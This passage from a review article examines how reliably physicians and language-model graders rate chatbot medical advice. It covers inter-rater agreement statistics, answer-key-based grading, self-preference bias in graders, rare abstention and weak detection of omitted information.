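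Wu and colleagues call three scores concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. By this definition, the panel agreed on 95.5% of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. The definition is generous, because any three scores from 7 to 9 are concordant, as are any three from 1 to 3. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though one physician thinks that leaving the action out would do mild harm and another thinks it would do severe harm. The 95.5% therefore mostly reflects agreement on whether to do something, rather than on how much it mattered. It also leaves out the actions rated uncertain, on which disagreement is most likely.

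On 84% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, all three raters gave the same score, or two did and the third differed by one point. That is close agreement on a nine-point scale, but one point separates severe from moderate harm, so the unanimity rule has a large effect on the results.

Those results have changed between versions of the paper. In tests run mainly in May and June 2026, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Most of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates, with no clear differences among them.

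For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It would have made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested, so by this measure even the worst system was safer than no advice. An adviser who recommends nothing can only make errors of omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must contain an action that all three physicians rated 9. In the other 63 or so, no omission could count as severe. If agreement between two of the three physicians had been enough to make an error severe, the rates would probably have been higher for the systems and for doing nothing.

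These percentages describe what could happen if somebody carried out the advice exactly and did nothing else, in cases where a primary care doctor had been puzzled enough to ask for help. They are not rates of injury to patients, and Wu and colleagues make the same point about their absolute figures. The comparison between systems is more reliable, because all of them were tested on the same cases and rated in the same way.

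### Where physicians split in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test set from OpenAI, contains far more ratings but fewer per answer. Physicians read a chatbot's reply in a health conversation and judged, yes or no, whether it met a written criterion, such as one about referring an emergency or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two raters.

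The HealthBench physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They answered "yes" 77% of the time, so two raters would have disagreed by chance in about 35% of cases, which makes kappa roughly 0.4. That is better agreement than the MYCIN experts reached, but the task was easier, because the physicians judged one criterion at a time and the MYCIN experts had to accept or reject a whole treatment for meningitis. The HealthBench physicians disagreed in 26% of cases for criteria about emergency referrals and 30% for criteria about asking for more information.

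Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the verdicts came from. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of it, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case, and the topic, the wording of the criterion and the length of the reply explained little of it. Replacing unusually strict or lenient raters would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

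The 81.8% includes both disagreement between raters and differences in reply quality that both raters saw the same way, because the calculation had no separate term for the quality of each reply. Judging from how often the raters disagreed, these differences in quality make up perhaps a quarter of the 81.8%.

Some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians rating inconsistently. No physician in HealthBench rated the same case twice, so nobody can measure this directly. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

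In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to whether information was missing or the medicine itself was uncertain. The raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

Raters may disagree more when a question leaves out facts because they fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that it burns when she urinates, but not whether she is pregnant. A rater who imagines a healthy woman of 30 may pass a reply that another rater, thinking of pregnancy, would fail. When the evidence itself is uncertain, both raters may know this and agree that the reply should say so. But the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would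 leave most of the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether it mattered if physicians were rating within their own specialty, and found no effect. The test was weak because the data don't include the raters' specialties. A language model had sorted the questions by field, and the researchers assumed that each physician's specialty was the field that came up most often in the questions they received. On average, that field made up only 42% of a physician's questions, so many of the guesses were presumably wrong, which would hide a real difference.

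Another problem with using disagreement to test for expertise is that it can't show which rater is right, even with good data on their specialties. If a cardiologist notices errors about the heart that a family doctor misses, the two will disagree more often, even though the cardiologist is the better rater.

### Agreement is lowest on harm

Raters can agree that an answer is accurate but disagree about whether it is dangerous. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots ten questions about bone stress injuries, such as stress fractures in runners. Five experts with at least 15 years' experience rated the 50 answers on seven qualities, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

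The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but is less distorted when most ratings are similar. Agreement was 0.84 for accuracy, 0.29 for harm, and between 0.72 and 0.86 for every other quality.

Gandini and colleagues explain this by saying that harm depends on context and individual clinical judgement. A partly correct recommendation may be harmless for one injury and risky for another. The panel also included surgeons, sports physicians, physiotherapists and radiologists, who may worry about different things. The form may also have contributed. It defined harm as the "quality of response leading to negative outcomes" and asked for a mark from very poor to excellent, so some raters may have been unsure whether a 5 meant very safe or very harmful.

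NOHARM's physicians agreed much more closely, although their scale also measured harm. They rated single actions, with a definition for each level of severity, while Gandini and colleagues' experts had to imagine everything that might follow from a long answer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures and topics, but it suggests that researchers who want reliable ratings of harm should ask about specific actions and define the levels.

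### What two raters can establish

Panels are often smaller than these. In a BMJ Open study, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025, and two experts rated the 250 answers. They rated 30% "somewhat" problematic and 19.6% "highly" problematic, for a total of 49.6%, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). Many news outlets reported that chatbots give bad medical advice half the time.

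The study doesn't support such a general claim. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, explains that the researchers chose fields prone to misinformation, including stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that these choices may have overstated how common problematic answers are. More raters would not have solved this, because it comes from the questions. The chatbots are also old. The paper appeared in April 2026, 14 months after the tests, and companies have released several generations of models since.

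A small panel can still show that a certain kind of failure happens. One expert or librarian is enough to establish that no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references and that some references were invented. The contrast between types of question is also informative, because questions that asked for a list or an open answer produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, while closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced about nine.

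The 30% of answers rated "somewhat problematic" is a less certain figure. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Applying that definition takes some judgement about harm, and the answers in this middle category are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The criteria were written in advance, which helps, but when two raters disagree there is no majority, so the result depends on how they settle it. A different pair of experts might have rated noticeably more or fewer of the same 250 answers "somewhat problematic".

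### What a rater needs to know

Nearly all of these raters were qualified clinicians, so the studies don't test what a medical licence adds. The human prescribers in the MYCIN study provide some indirect evidence. The student, who had just finished six weeks in infectious diseases, missed a treatable cause in three of the ten cases. Someone who would choose an ineffective drug would probably approve one too. But more training doesn't guarantee better prescribing, since the experts rated one of the five specialists slightly lower than the resident.

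There is also no good direct comparison of specialists and generalists as raters. The HealthBench test could not have detected much, and Wu and colleagues put at least two specialists on every case without reporting how a panel of generalists would have done. Their cases are an argument for specialists, because in each one a generalist had asked a specialist what to do, so a panel of generalists might well miss omissions in the answer. In a randomised study of the same cases, generalists' own plans scored below those of many AI systems, even when the generalists had AI help. But for a bladder infection, a family doctor who treats several a week may be at least as good a judge as a professor of infectious diseases.

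Knowledge of local practice also matters, but it is hard to combine with independence. Critics of the first MYCIN study objected that all the reviewers came from Stanford, where the program was built, when prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region. The meningitis study used only outsiders, who had no reason to favour Stanford's habits but were less likely to know which bacteria were resistant there. Wu and colleagues had specialists from different institutions review the cases, and those reviewers often adjusted recommendations that reflected one hospital's practice. The resulting standard is acceptable in many places but may not be the best advice in any one of them.

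Rating also takes time. In the second MYCIN study, the researchers paid ten specialists a small fee to review 15 cases each, and some took more than a year to return their booklets. The meningitis study took less than half as long because the form was shorter. NOHARM required an average of about 440 ratings from each physician. Researchers can put in this much effort once for a reusable test set, but not for every answer a chatbot gives. Wu and colleagues note that manual review can't keep up even with the release of new models.

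Finally, a rater needs the facts about the patient. Reviewers in the first MYCIN study had only a printout of the program's questions and answers, and complained that they could not get a feel for the patients. In the second study the researchers gave them copies of the charts. In real electronic consultations the specialist can open the patient's record, but NOHARM's raters had only the written case, to which the researchers had added clarifying details. The HealthBench results suggest that such details make raters agree more. They may also make the panel's task easier than a clinician's in practice, where nobody has checked beforehand that the record contains what the decision requires.

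### Whether disagreement means there is no standard

Experts disagree mostly about middling cases, so accepted practice can exist even though the experts in the MYCIN study accepted the Stanford specialists' treatments in only 55.5% of ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities. In HealthBench, physicians split on just 1.9% of cases where the replies had passed almost every judgement. The NOHARM panel rarely disagreed about whether an action was right or wrong once it had set aside the uncertain ones.

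The evidence that physicians agree is better for clearly good answers than for clearly bad ones. Physicians still split in 38.5% of cases where HealthBench replies had passed fewer than half of the judgements. The analysis is also partly circular because quality and disagreement are measured from the same votes, so a reply that almost everybody passed can't have had many splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case's own votes out of its quality score, the pattern remained but was weaker.

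The MYCIN experts' disagreements also look less serious when examined in detail. Those who wanted one drug and those who wanted two were both covering the most likely cause, and differed over how cautious to be about the others. But every expert who thought that a patient had tuberculosis rejected a prescription of two ordinary antibiotics. Accepted practice in such cases is a range of treatments without exact limits, but experts can still recognise a treatment that is far outside it.

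A panel's rules can allow for disagreement among raters. NOHARM does not count actions in the uncertain range as errors, and it classes an error as severe only when all three raters agree. The drawback is that a minority is sometimes right. In the MYCIN study, five of the ten prescribers gave no effective drug in the case of tuberculous meningitis, and two of those five were specialists. If half of a pool of raters would miss such a diagnosis, all three members of a panel drawn from it would recognise it only one time in eight. A rule requiring unanimity would then usually class a potentially fatal mistake as less than severe.

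## Automated evaluators that grade against an expert answer key

To avoid rating every answer by hand, researchers often have clinicians write an answer key for each test case, then use a language model to compare new answers with it. The key can be a rubric or a reference answer, such as the reply a specialist actually gave.

Grading by language models has spread quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 health studies that used it, with or without an answer key. Seven appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Only eight were mainly about treatment, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as diagnosis and writing clinical notes.

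### From free text to a score

The simplest graders answer one yes-or-no question at a time. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese test set of 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria written by clinical experts. For each criterion, the grading model receives the conversation and the criterion, then returns a short explanation and a verdict of met or not met. The model is also instructed not to be too literal. If a criterion says "such as" and lists examples, an answer can pass without mentioning all of them.

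NOHARM's grading takes more steps because its key lists dozens of possible actions per case, both good and bad. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, picks out the separate actions an answer recommends, then marks each action in the key as not addressed, partially addressed or fully addressed. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviews the result and corrects mistakes. A formula then combines the marks with the physicians' ratings.

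Wu and colleagues print shortened versions of two answers about the woman with melanoma who had a severe reaction to nivolumab. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the slower infusion with other drugs and warning her that a second reaction could be worse. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and telling her which symptoms should send her to the emergency room. The table shows invented ratings of both answers against a simplified key.

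| Action in the key | Physicians' rating | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose | Appropriate; severe harm if omitted | 24 | Not addressed | Fully addressed |
| Refer to an allergy specialist | Appropriate; moderate harm if omitted | 8 | Not addressed | Fully addressed |
| Explain which symptoms need emergency care | Appropriate; moderate harm if omitted | 8 | Partially addressed | Fully addressed |
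| Give the next infusion more slowly, with other drugs | Inappropriate; moderate harm if done | 8 | Fully addressed | Not addressed |

The weights are the ones NOHARM uses: 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. A partial match counts for half. The score combines two fractions:

recall = weight of the appropriate actions the answer covers / weight of all appropriate actions in the key

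precision = weight of the appropriate actions the answer covers / weight of all the actions it covers, good and bad

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer earns 4 of the 40 available points, a recall of 10%. Its precision is 4 / (4 + 8), or 33%. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.15. GPT-5.5's answer has perfect recall and precision, so its F1 score is 1.

A single matching decision can change the result a lot. Suppose GPT-5.5 had written that giving the drug again was unsafe but had not explicitly told the doctor to hold the next dose. Most physicians would take that instruction as implied. If the strict grader counted it as an omission, recall would fall to 16/40, the score would drop from 1 to 0.57, and the answer would count as containing a severe error.

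The score also depends on the error weights. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of systems stayed stable when they changed the weights slightly, not because of any medical judgment that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

### How closely graders match physicians

OpenAI tested its grader for HealthBench on criteria that physicians had already judged. Arora and colleagues (2025) reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for the model GPT-4.1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and a grader that always did so would score about 0.44. No grader can score 1 in practice, because the physicians often disagreed with each other and a grader can't match both sides.

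For NOHARM, three physicians did the same matching task as the grader and produced 1,410 labels. The grader's average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. Wu and colleagues also tried other models for the review step and got 0.816 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.801 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are weighted kappas, which count "partially" versus "fully" as a smaller disagreement than "not" versus "fully". Agreement was high for both people and models, probably because they only had to judge whether a text recommended a particular action.

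Agreement is lower when the question is whether a whole answer is right. Many of the same Stanford researchers tested this separately in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), using 40 real electronic consultations (eConsults). GPT-4.1 answered each primary care doctor's question. Three internal medicine physicians then judged whether its answer agreed with the specialist's original advice, and the majority accepted 20 answers and rejected 20. Four language models did the same task. DeepSeek R1 agreed most closely with the physicians' majority, with a kappa of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90).

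The published figures also imply that DeepSeek R1's only mistakes were accepting answers that the physicians had rejected. The physicians accepted 20 answers and rejected 20, so chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.75 means that DeepSeek R1 agreed with them on 35 of the 40. Its F1 score for accepted answers was 0.89, which is only possible if it accepted all 20 of the answers they accepted and five of the 20 they rejected. It therefore caught 75% of the bad answers (its sensitivity) and flagged none of the good ones (a specificity of 100%). With so few cases, the share of bad answers that it misses could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

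The eConsult researchers also tried a more systematic method, in which a model split each AI answer into about 25 claims and checked each one against the specialist's reply. This method did worse, with a kappa of 0.40. The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their judgment, while the claim-by-claim method counted every claim equally. NOHARM's severity weights are one way to address this problem, but they require physicians to rate every action beforehand.

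Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to grade answers in a set of medical tests called MedHELM. Each model marked each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the panel's score was the average of the nine marks. The criteria were the same for every case in a test, and the models used a reference answer only where needed, so this answer key is looser than NOHARM's.

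Twenty clinicians marked 56 of the same answers. Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and how much from disagreement between the raters:

ICC = (variation between answers − leftover disagreement between raters) / variation between answers

A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly about which answers are better and by how much, and 0 means their scores have nothing in common. Agreement was 0.47 between the panel of models and the clinicians, and averaged 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. But the confidence interval for the panel runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the study doesn't show that the panel agreed with the clinicians more than they agreed with each other. The study also compared the panel with an average of at least two clinicians'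 scores, which is steadier than one clinician's scores and easier to agree with.

Both figures overstate how closely two raters agree, because this version of the ICC measures the reliability of their averaged scores. An ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31 between the panel and the clinicians. Of the 56 answers, 31 were clinical notes, not advice. On the other 25, which answered medical questions, the panel did better, with an ICC of 0.63 compared with 0.52 between clinicians.

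*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is a German study and the validation with the most physicians per answer. It used 3,800 questions, each a sentence with one gap, from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Five language models filled the gaps, and physicians marked every answer as correct or incorrect, or declined to judge it. Nine language models then marked the same answers in the same way. The researchers call the test set MedQADE.

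All ten physicians marked a core set of 200 questions. On these, the best evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority. Each physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The other eight evaluators ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. These were mostly small, cheap models running at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. But filling a gap with a word or short phrase is much simpler than advising a patient, and the answers are much simpler to mark.

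### What agreement with a key shows

These figures mostly measure how well a model matches text to something clinicians wrote, so they don't show that the model knows accepted practice. Suppose somebody swapped the ratings in the melanoma key, so that holding the next dose became a severe error and repeating the infusion became essential. The grader could find the same actions in the same answers, and its kappa with the physicians would still be 0.804, but it would give the dangerous answer the higher score.

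The eConsult study's instructions to the judging models include an example. A patient is taking medication for an underactive thyroid, and an old blood test suggests that the dose is too low. The specialist wants new blood tests before changing it, while the AI recommends raising the dose straight away. The correct verdict is "discordant", whichever of them is right. The researchers warn readers not to assume that the specialists' care was the best possible.

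Matching takes some medical knowledge. Under MedQADE's marking instructions, "phylloquinone" is correct where the card says "vitamin K", because it is the chemical name for the same thing, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague. A person with no medical training might mark "phylloquinone" wrong even with the card. Philipp and colleagues also told both physicians and models to treat the card's answer as guidance, not as the standard for marking, so their results reflect both matching and medical knowledge, in unknown proportions.

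Bedi and colleagues also scored the answers with BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, without marking criteria or instructions about medicine. Its ICC with the clinicians was 0.44 overall, compared with 0.47 for the panel, and 0.67 on the medical questions, compared with 0.63 for the panel. The sample is too small to say which is better. Still, the similarity score did about as well as three large models with detailed instructions, so agreement at that level is weak evidence that the models understand what makes advice safe.

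An answer key also can't be used to check advice that its writers didn't consider. In the eConsult study, the specialist's reply did not address 49% of the claims in the AI's answers. Some of these extra claims may have been useful and others wrong, but comparing them with the reply can't show which. The judging models were told to reject any answer that recommended a drug or procedure the specialist had not, so they could reject an answer because of a good addition.

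Answer keys contain mistakes too. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference answers in one of their tests relied on facts from a patient's record that the AI systems never received. Excluding the suspect answers did not change the ranking of the systems.

The choice of test can change which kind of system appears to follow accepted practice more closely. On NOHARM, specialised clinical tools beat general chatbots. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues found the reverse in a 2026 comparison in Nature Medicine, which used exam questions, HealthBench conversations and real queries from clinicians. One of that paper's reviewers asked about the contrast, according to the published *Peer Review File*. The questions and software versions differed between the two studies, so both results may be right.

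### Why matching physicians is a modest bar

Researchers often conclude that an evaluator is good enough because it agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the physicians agree. Suppose two physicians each judge 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, and an evaluator that is also right 90% of the time will agree with each of them on 82%. But if the physicians are right only 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of answers, and an evaluator can match that while being wrong about one answer in five.

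In the eConsult study, the physicians' verdicts were unanimous in only 61% of cases, and the kappas between pairs of physicians were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.59. The paper's summary compares DeepSeek R1's 0.75 with 0.69 to 0.90 for physicians, but the physicians' figures are inflated because each physician was compared with a majority that included their own vote. A fairer comparison is between DeepSeek R1 and each physician separately, which gives kappas of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.55. By that measure, it agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other, but it still accepted a quarter of the answers that the majority rejected.

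In MedQADE, physicians also agreed more with the majority than with each other. The average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. A majority is a better standard because one person's mistake rarely changes the result. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the physicians' majority on 12% of answers, about as often as a typical physician did.

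An evaluator is riskier than a physician with the same error rate because it tends to repeat a mistake every time a similar answer comes up, in every system it grades. Different physicians tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion catches some of them. Philipp and colleagues tested whether combining evaluators would help by having many groups drawn from seven models vote on the grades. The best group of five had a kappa of only 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers picked the group on the same questions they scored it on, which should have raised its score. The models may have shared many of their errors, or the weaker members may have cancelled out the benefit.

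Kappa also doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters. In NOHARM's validation, overlooking a recommendation to withhold a dangerous drug counts the same as overlooking a recommendation for a routine blood test, if the two verdicts being compared are equally far apart in both cases. A grader could therefore have a good kappa and still be unreliable on the few actions that determine whether an answer contains a severe error.

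The bar is more adequate for comparing systems, because many of the random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of answers. When Vishwanath and colleagues' physicians rated answers from 1 to 4, their agreement on individual answers was only 0.10 to 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works much like kappa. Ratings that noisy can't be used to approve one patient's advice, yet all 12 physicians ranked the general chatbots above the clinical tools.

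### Graders that favour their own answers

Marking errors that always favour the same system do not cancel out. Philipp and colleagues tested for such errors by having five models mark their own answers and comparing those marks with the ones unrelated models gave the same answers. Four of the five gave their own answers higher marks than the unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, models also favoured answers from other models in the same family, by 4 to 12 points.

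There were exceptions. Qwen3-4B marked its own answers 4 points lower than unrelated models did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked answers from the related Gemini 2.5 Flash 6 points lower.

Some of this may not be favouritism. A model that marks every answer generously would also mark its own generously, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. A model may also fill a gap wrongly because it has a fact wrong, and it may well then accept the same wrong answer when marking. That is as bad in a checker as favouritism, because the checker would miss the mistakes it makes itself.

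Either way, the effect is large enough to change a ranking. The physicians judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66% of the MedQADE questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano 57%. A 10-point bonus for GPT-5 Nano alone would put it ahead.

A reviewer raised this objection to the first version of a paper by Vishwanath and colleagues. That version used HealthBench, which OpenAI wrote, and the only grader was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the top-scoring systems. The reviewer called this circular and argued that the lack of any blinded marking by physicians "severely weakens confidence in the reported performance differences". The problem extends beyond this paper. Li and colleagues found that 90 of their 134 studies used an OpenAI model as a grader, and OpenAI released a further test set, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026.

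One answer to the objection is to use graders from several developers. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These were also the three general models being tested, so each still had one vote on its own answers but could no longer decide the outcome alone. The reviewer called this a reasonable fix that left some circularity. NOHARM uses Google's models as graders, and Wu and colleagues checked its results with graders from other developers. OpenAI's models still performed best when Claude and Gemini did the grading, so favouritism can't explain their lead.

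Such precautions are uncommon. Only 18 of the studies in Li and colleagues' review (13%) combined several judgements into one, sometimes from repeated runs of a single model. Eight (6%) used methods to reduce known biases, such as swapping the order of two answers, because graders can prefer whichever comes first. Graders can also prefer longer answers, and a rubric of desirable actions can add to this bias because a long answer has more chances to mention each action. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty for length, the ranking of systems barely changed.

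Mixing models from different developers doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share, so physicians also need to grade a sample. Vishwanath and colleagues added 100 questions that clinicians had asked a chatbot at a New York hospital system. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three per answer, without knowing which system had written them. The general chatbots averaged 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4 and the two clinical tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24, which supported the automated result. The reviewer replied that the physicians' ratings should now be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement.

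Li and colleagues recorded whether each study in their review had compared its automated grader with human experts, and they list insufficient human validation among the method's risks. In the studies that reported a comparison, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. A grader that does well on clinical notes therefore needs a new check before anyone relies on it for treatment advice. Philipp and colleagues recommend repeating such checks periodically, because companies update their models and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

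### Graders that almost never decline to judge

Physicians marking the MedQADE answers could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge, and they did so more often as the questions got harder. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

The language models could also abstain and had the same instructions, but seven of the nine abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 answers. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained more often, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, but they were the least accurate models. Their abstentions did not clearly increase with difficulty, so these weren't a useful warning either.

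A model that rarely abstains isn't necessarily overconfident. The instructions allowed abstention only for lack of expertise, and a neurologist grading an answer about skin disease has more reason to abstain than a model trained on every specialty. Being able to skip answers probably also raised the physicians' agreement scores, which exclude skipped answers. The evaluators that never abstained were scored on every answer, including those to the hardest questions.

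But Gemini 3 Flash was wrong by the physicians' standard on about one answer in eight, and its verdicts did not show which ones. When a physician abstains, the researchers know that someone else should check the answer. If a model always gives a verdict, they would have to re-mark a random sample to find its mistakes, and the model would have marked most of that sample correctly. Philipp and colleagues suggest testing whether evaluators can learn to abstain on the answers they are likely to get wrong. The two weakest models show that abstaining more often is not enough.

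## Automated evaluators that judge without an answer key

No clinician has written a rubric for the question that the woman with the bladder infection asks a chatbot, and nobody could write one for every question patients will ask. An evaluator that checks advice in live use has only the conversation, some general instructions and the medical knowledge in its training data. High agreement with physicians on a test such as NOHARM, where clinicians had already done the medical part of the job, is therefore weak evidence of how well an evaluator would judge advice in live use.

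### Spotting what an answer leaves out

Omissions are hard for such an evaluator to detect because nothing in the text points to them. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient leaves out something important.

DeLucia and colleagues used two sets of answers. The first, MedExpert, has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about pregnancy care and young adults' mental health. Five models answered each question, and clinicians listed what each of the 540 answers omitted and how much harm that could do. The researchers called an answer incomplete if it had an omission of at least moderate severity, and 34% of the answers did.

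The other 1,281 answers came from HealthBench, which supplies an "ideal" answer for many of its conversations. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria that physicians had written for that conversation. This standard was strict, since 77% of these ideal answers failed it. GPT-4.1 judged whether answers met the criteria, so the "clinician verdicts" on HealthBench are partly a model's.

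Three models then evaluated the answers, with three kinds of instructions. The simplest had the model rate, on a three-point scale, whether the answer left out anything it should have included. Another used a five-point scale based on potential harm. The most detailed had the model write its own checklist for the question and check the answer against each item.

The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 Mini scored the 0.66 with the harm scale on HealthBench. On MedExpert, no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.56.

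To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

The AUC was much higher, 0.85 to 0.93, when the evaluators had the physicians' HealthBench criteria as a checklist. DeLucia and colleagues set this result aside as circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to decide which answers were complete. It still gives an idea of how much easier the task is with a checklist.

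Adding worked examples to the instructions made the models flag more answers, but mostly didn't make them better at telling which answers to flag. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, Llama 3.3 caught 4% of the incomplete answers without examples and 47% with them. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

DeLucia and colleagues also compared what the evaluator and clinician found missing when both marked an answer incomplete. The omissions matched fully in only 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on her abdomen. The evaluator flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe. A program that rewrote the answer to fix the omissions the evaluator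 flagged would have left out the clinician's warning.

Both complaints about the weightlifting answer seem reasonable, so part of the mismatch may only reflect how many things an answer could usefully add. GPT-5 Mini also did the comparing, which adds some uncertainty. But the 24.6% may overstate how well the evaluators matched the physicians, because the published totals only add up if they include the runs in which the evaluators had the physicians' criteria, which the paper describes as excluded.

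When the evaluator and the clinician disagreed, the evaluator had either raised a false alarm or missed an omission. Depending on the instructions, 50% to 81% of the false alarms were about gaps that the clinician considered optional. In 49% to 77% of the misses, the evaluator's explanation showed no sign that it had detected the omission.

DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which OpenBioLLM, a model with extra medical training, agreed with human raters about missing content 89% of the time. In DeLucia and colleagues' own study, the same model using the same three-point scale caught about 1% of incomplete answers. The two results are compatible if most answers in the earlier study were complete and the model passed nearly every answer.

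The evaluators were weak by 2026 standards. Llama 3.3 and OpenBioLLM are open models from 2024 with 70 billion parameters each, and GPT-5 Mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, from August 2025. Stronger models may well do better. Clinicians disagree about omissions too, so it would help to know how closely a second clinician would have matched the first.

### Newer evaluators on real questions

More recent models have also had trouble matching specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then made the same comparisons without being given examples.

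The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, it can be converted into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order:

| Evaluator | Average tau with specialists | Pairs in the same order |
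|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | about 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | about 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | about 40% |

GPT-5.5 did worst partly because it favoured its own answers. These results are about judging which system gives better answers, which is easier than deciding whether a particular answer is safe. An evaluator could rank systems well by preferring clear, thorough writing and still miss a dangerous dose.

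Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe two other comparisons with clinicians. In a study by Shi and colleagues, more than 400 physicians rated real cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five evaluators with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best evaluator reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining evaluators helped little. Bokov and colleagues do not mention whether the evaluators in either study had a reference answer. If they did, these results would be more discouraging, because judging without one is harder.

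### General criteria that fit any answer

Clinicians can write a rubric of general criteria, such as "refers the user to professional help", and an evaluator can apply it to every answer.

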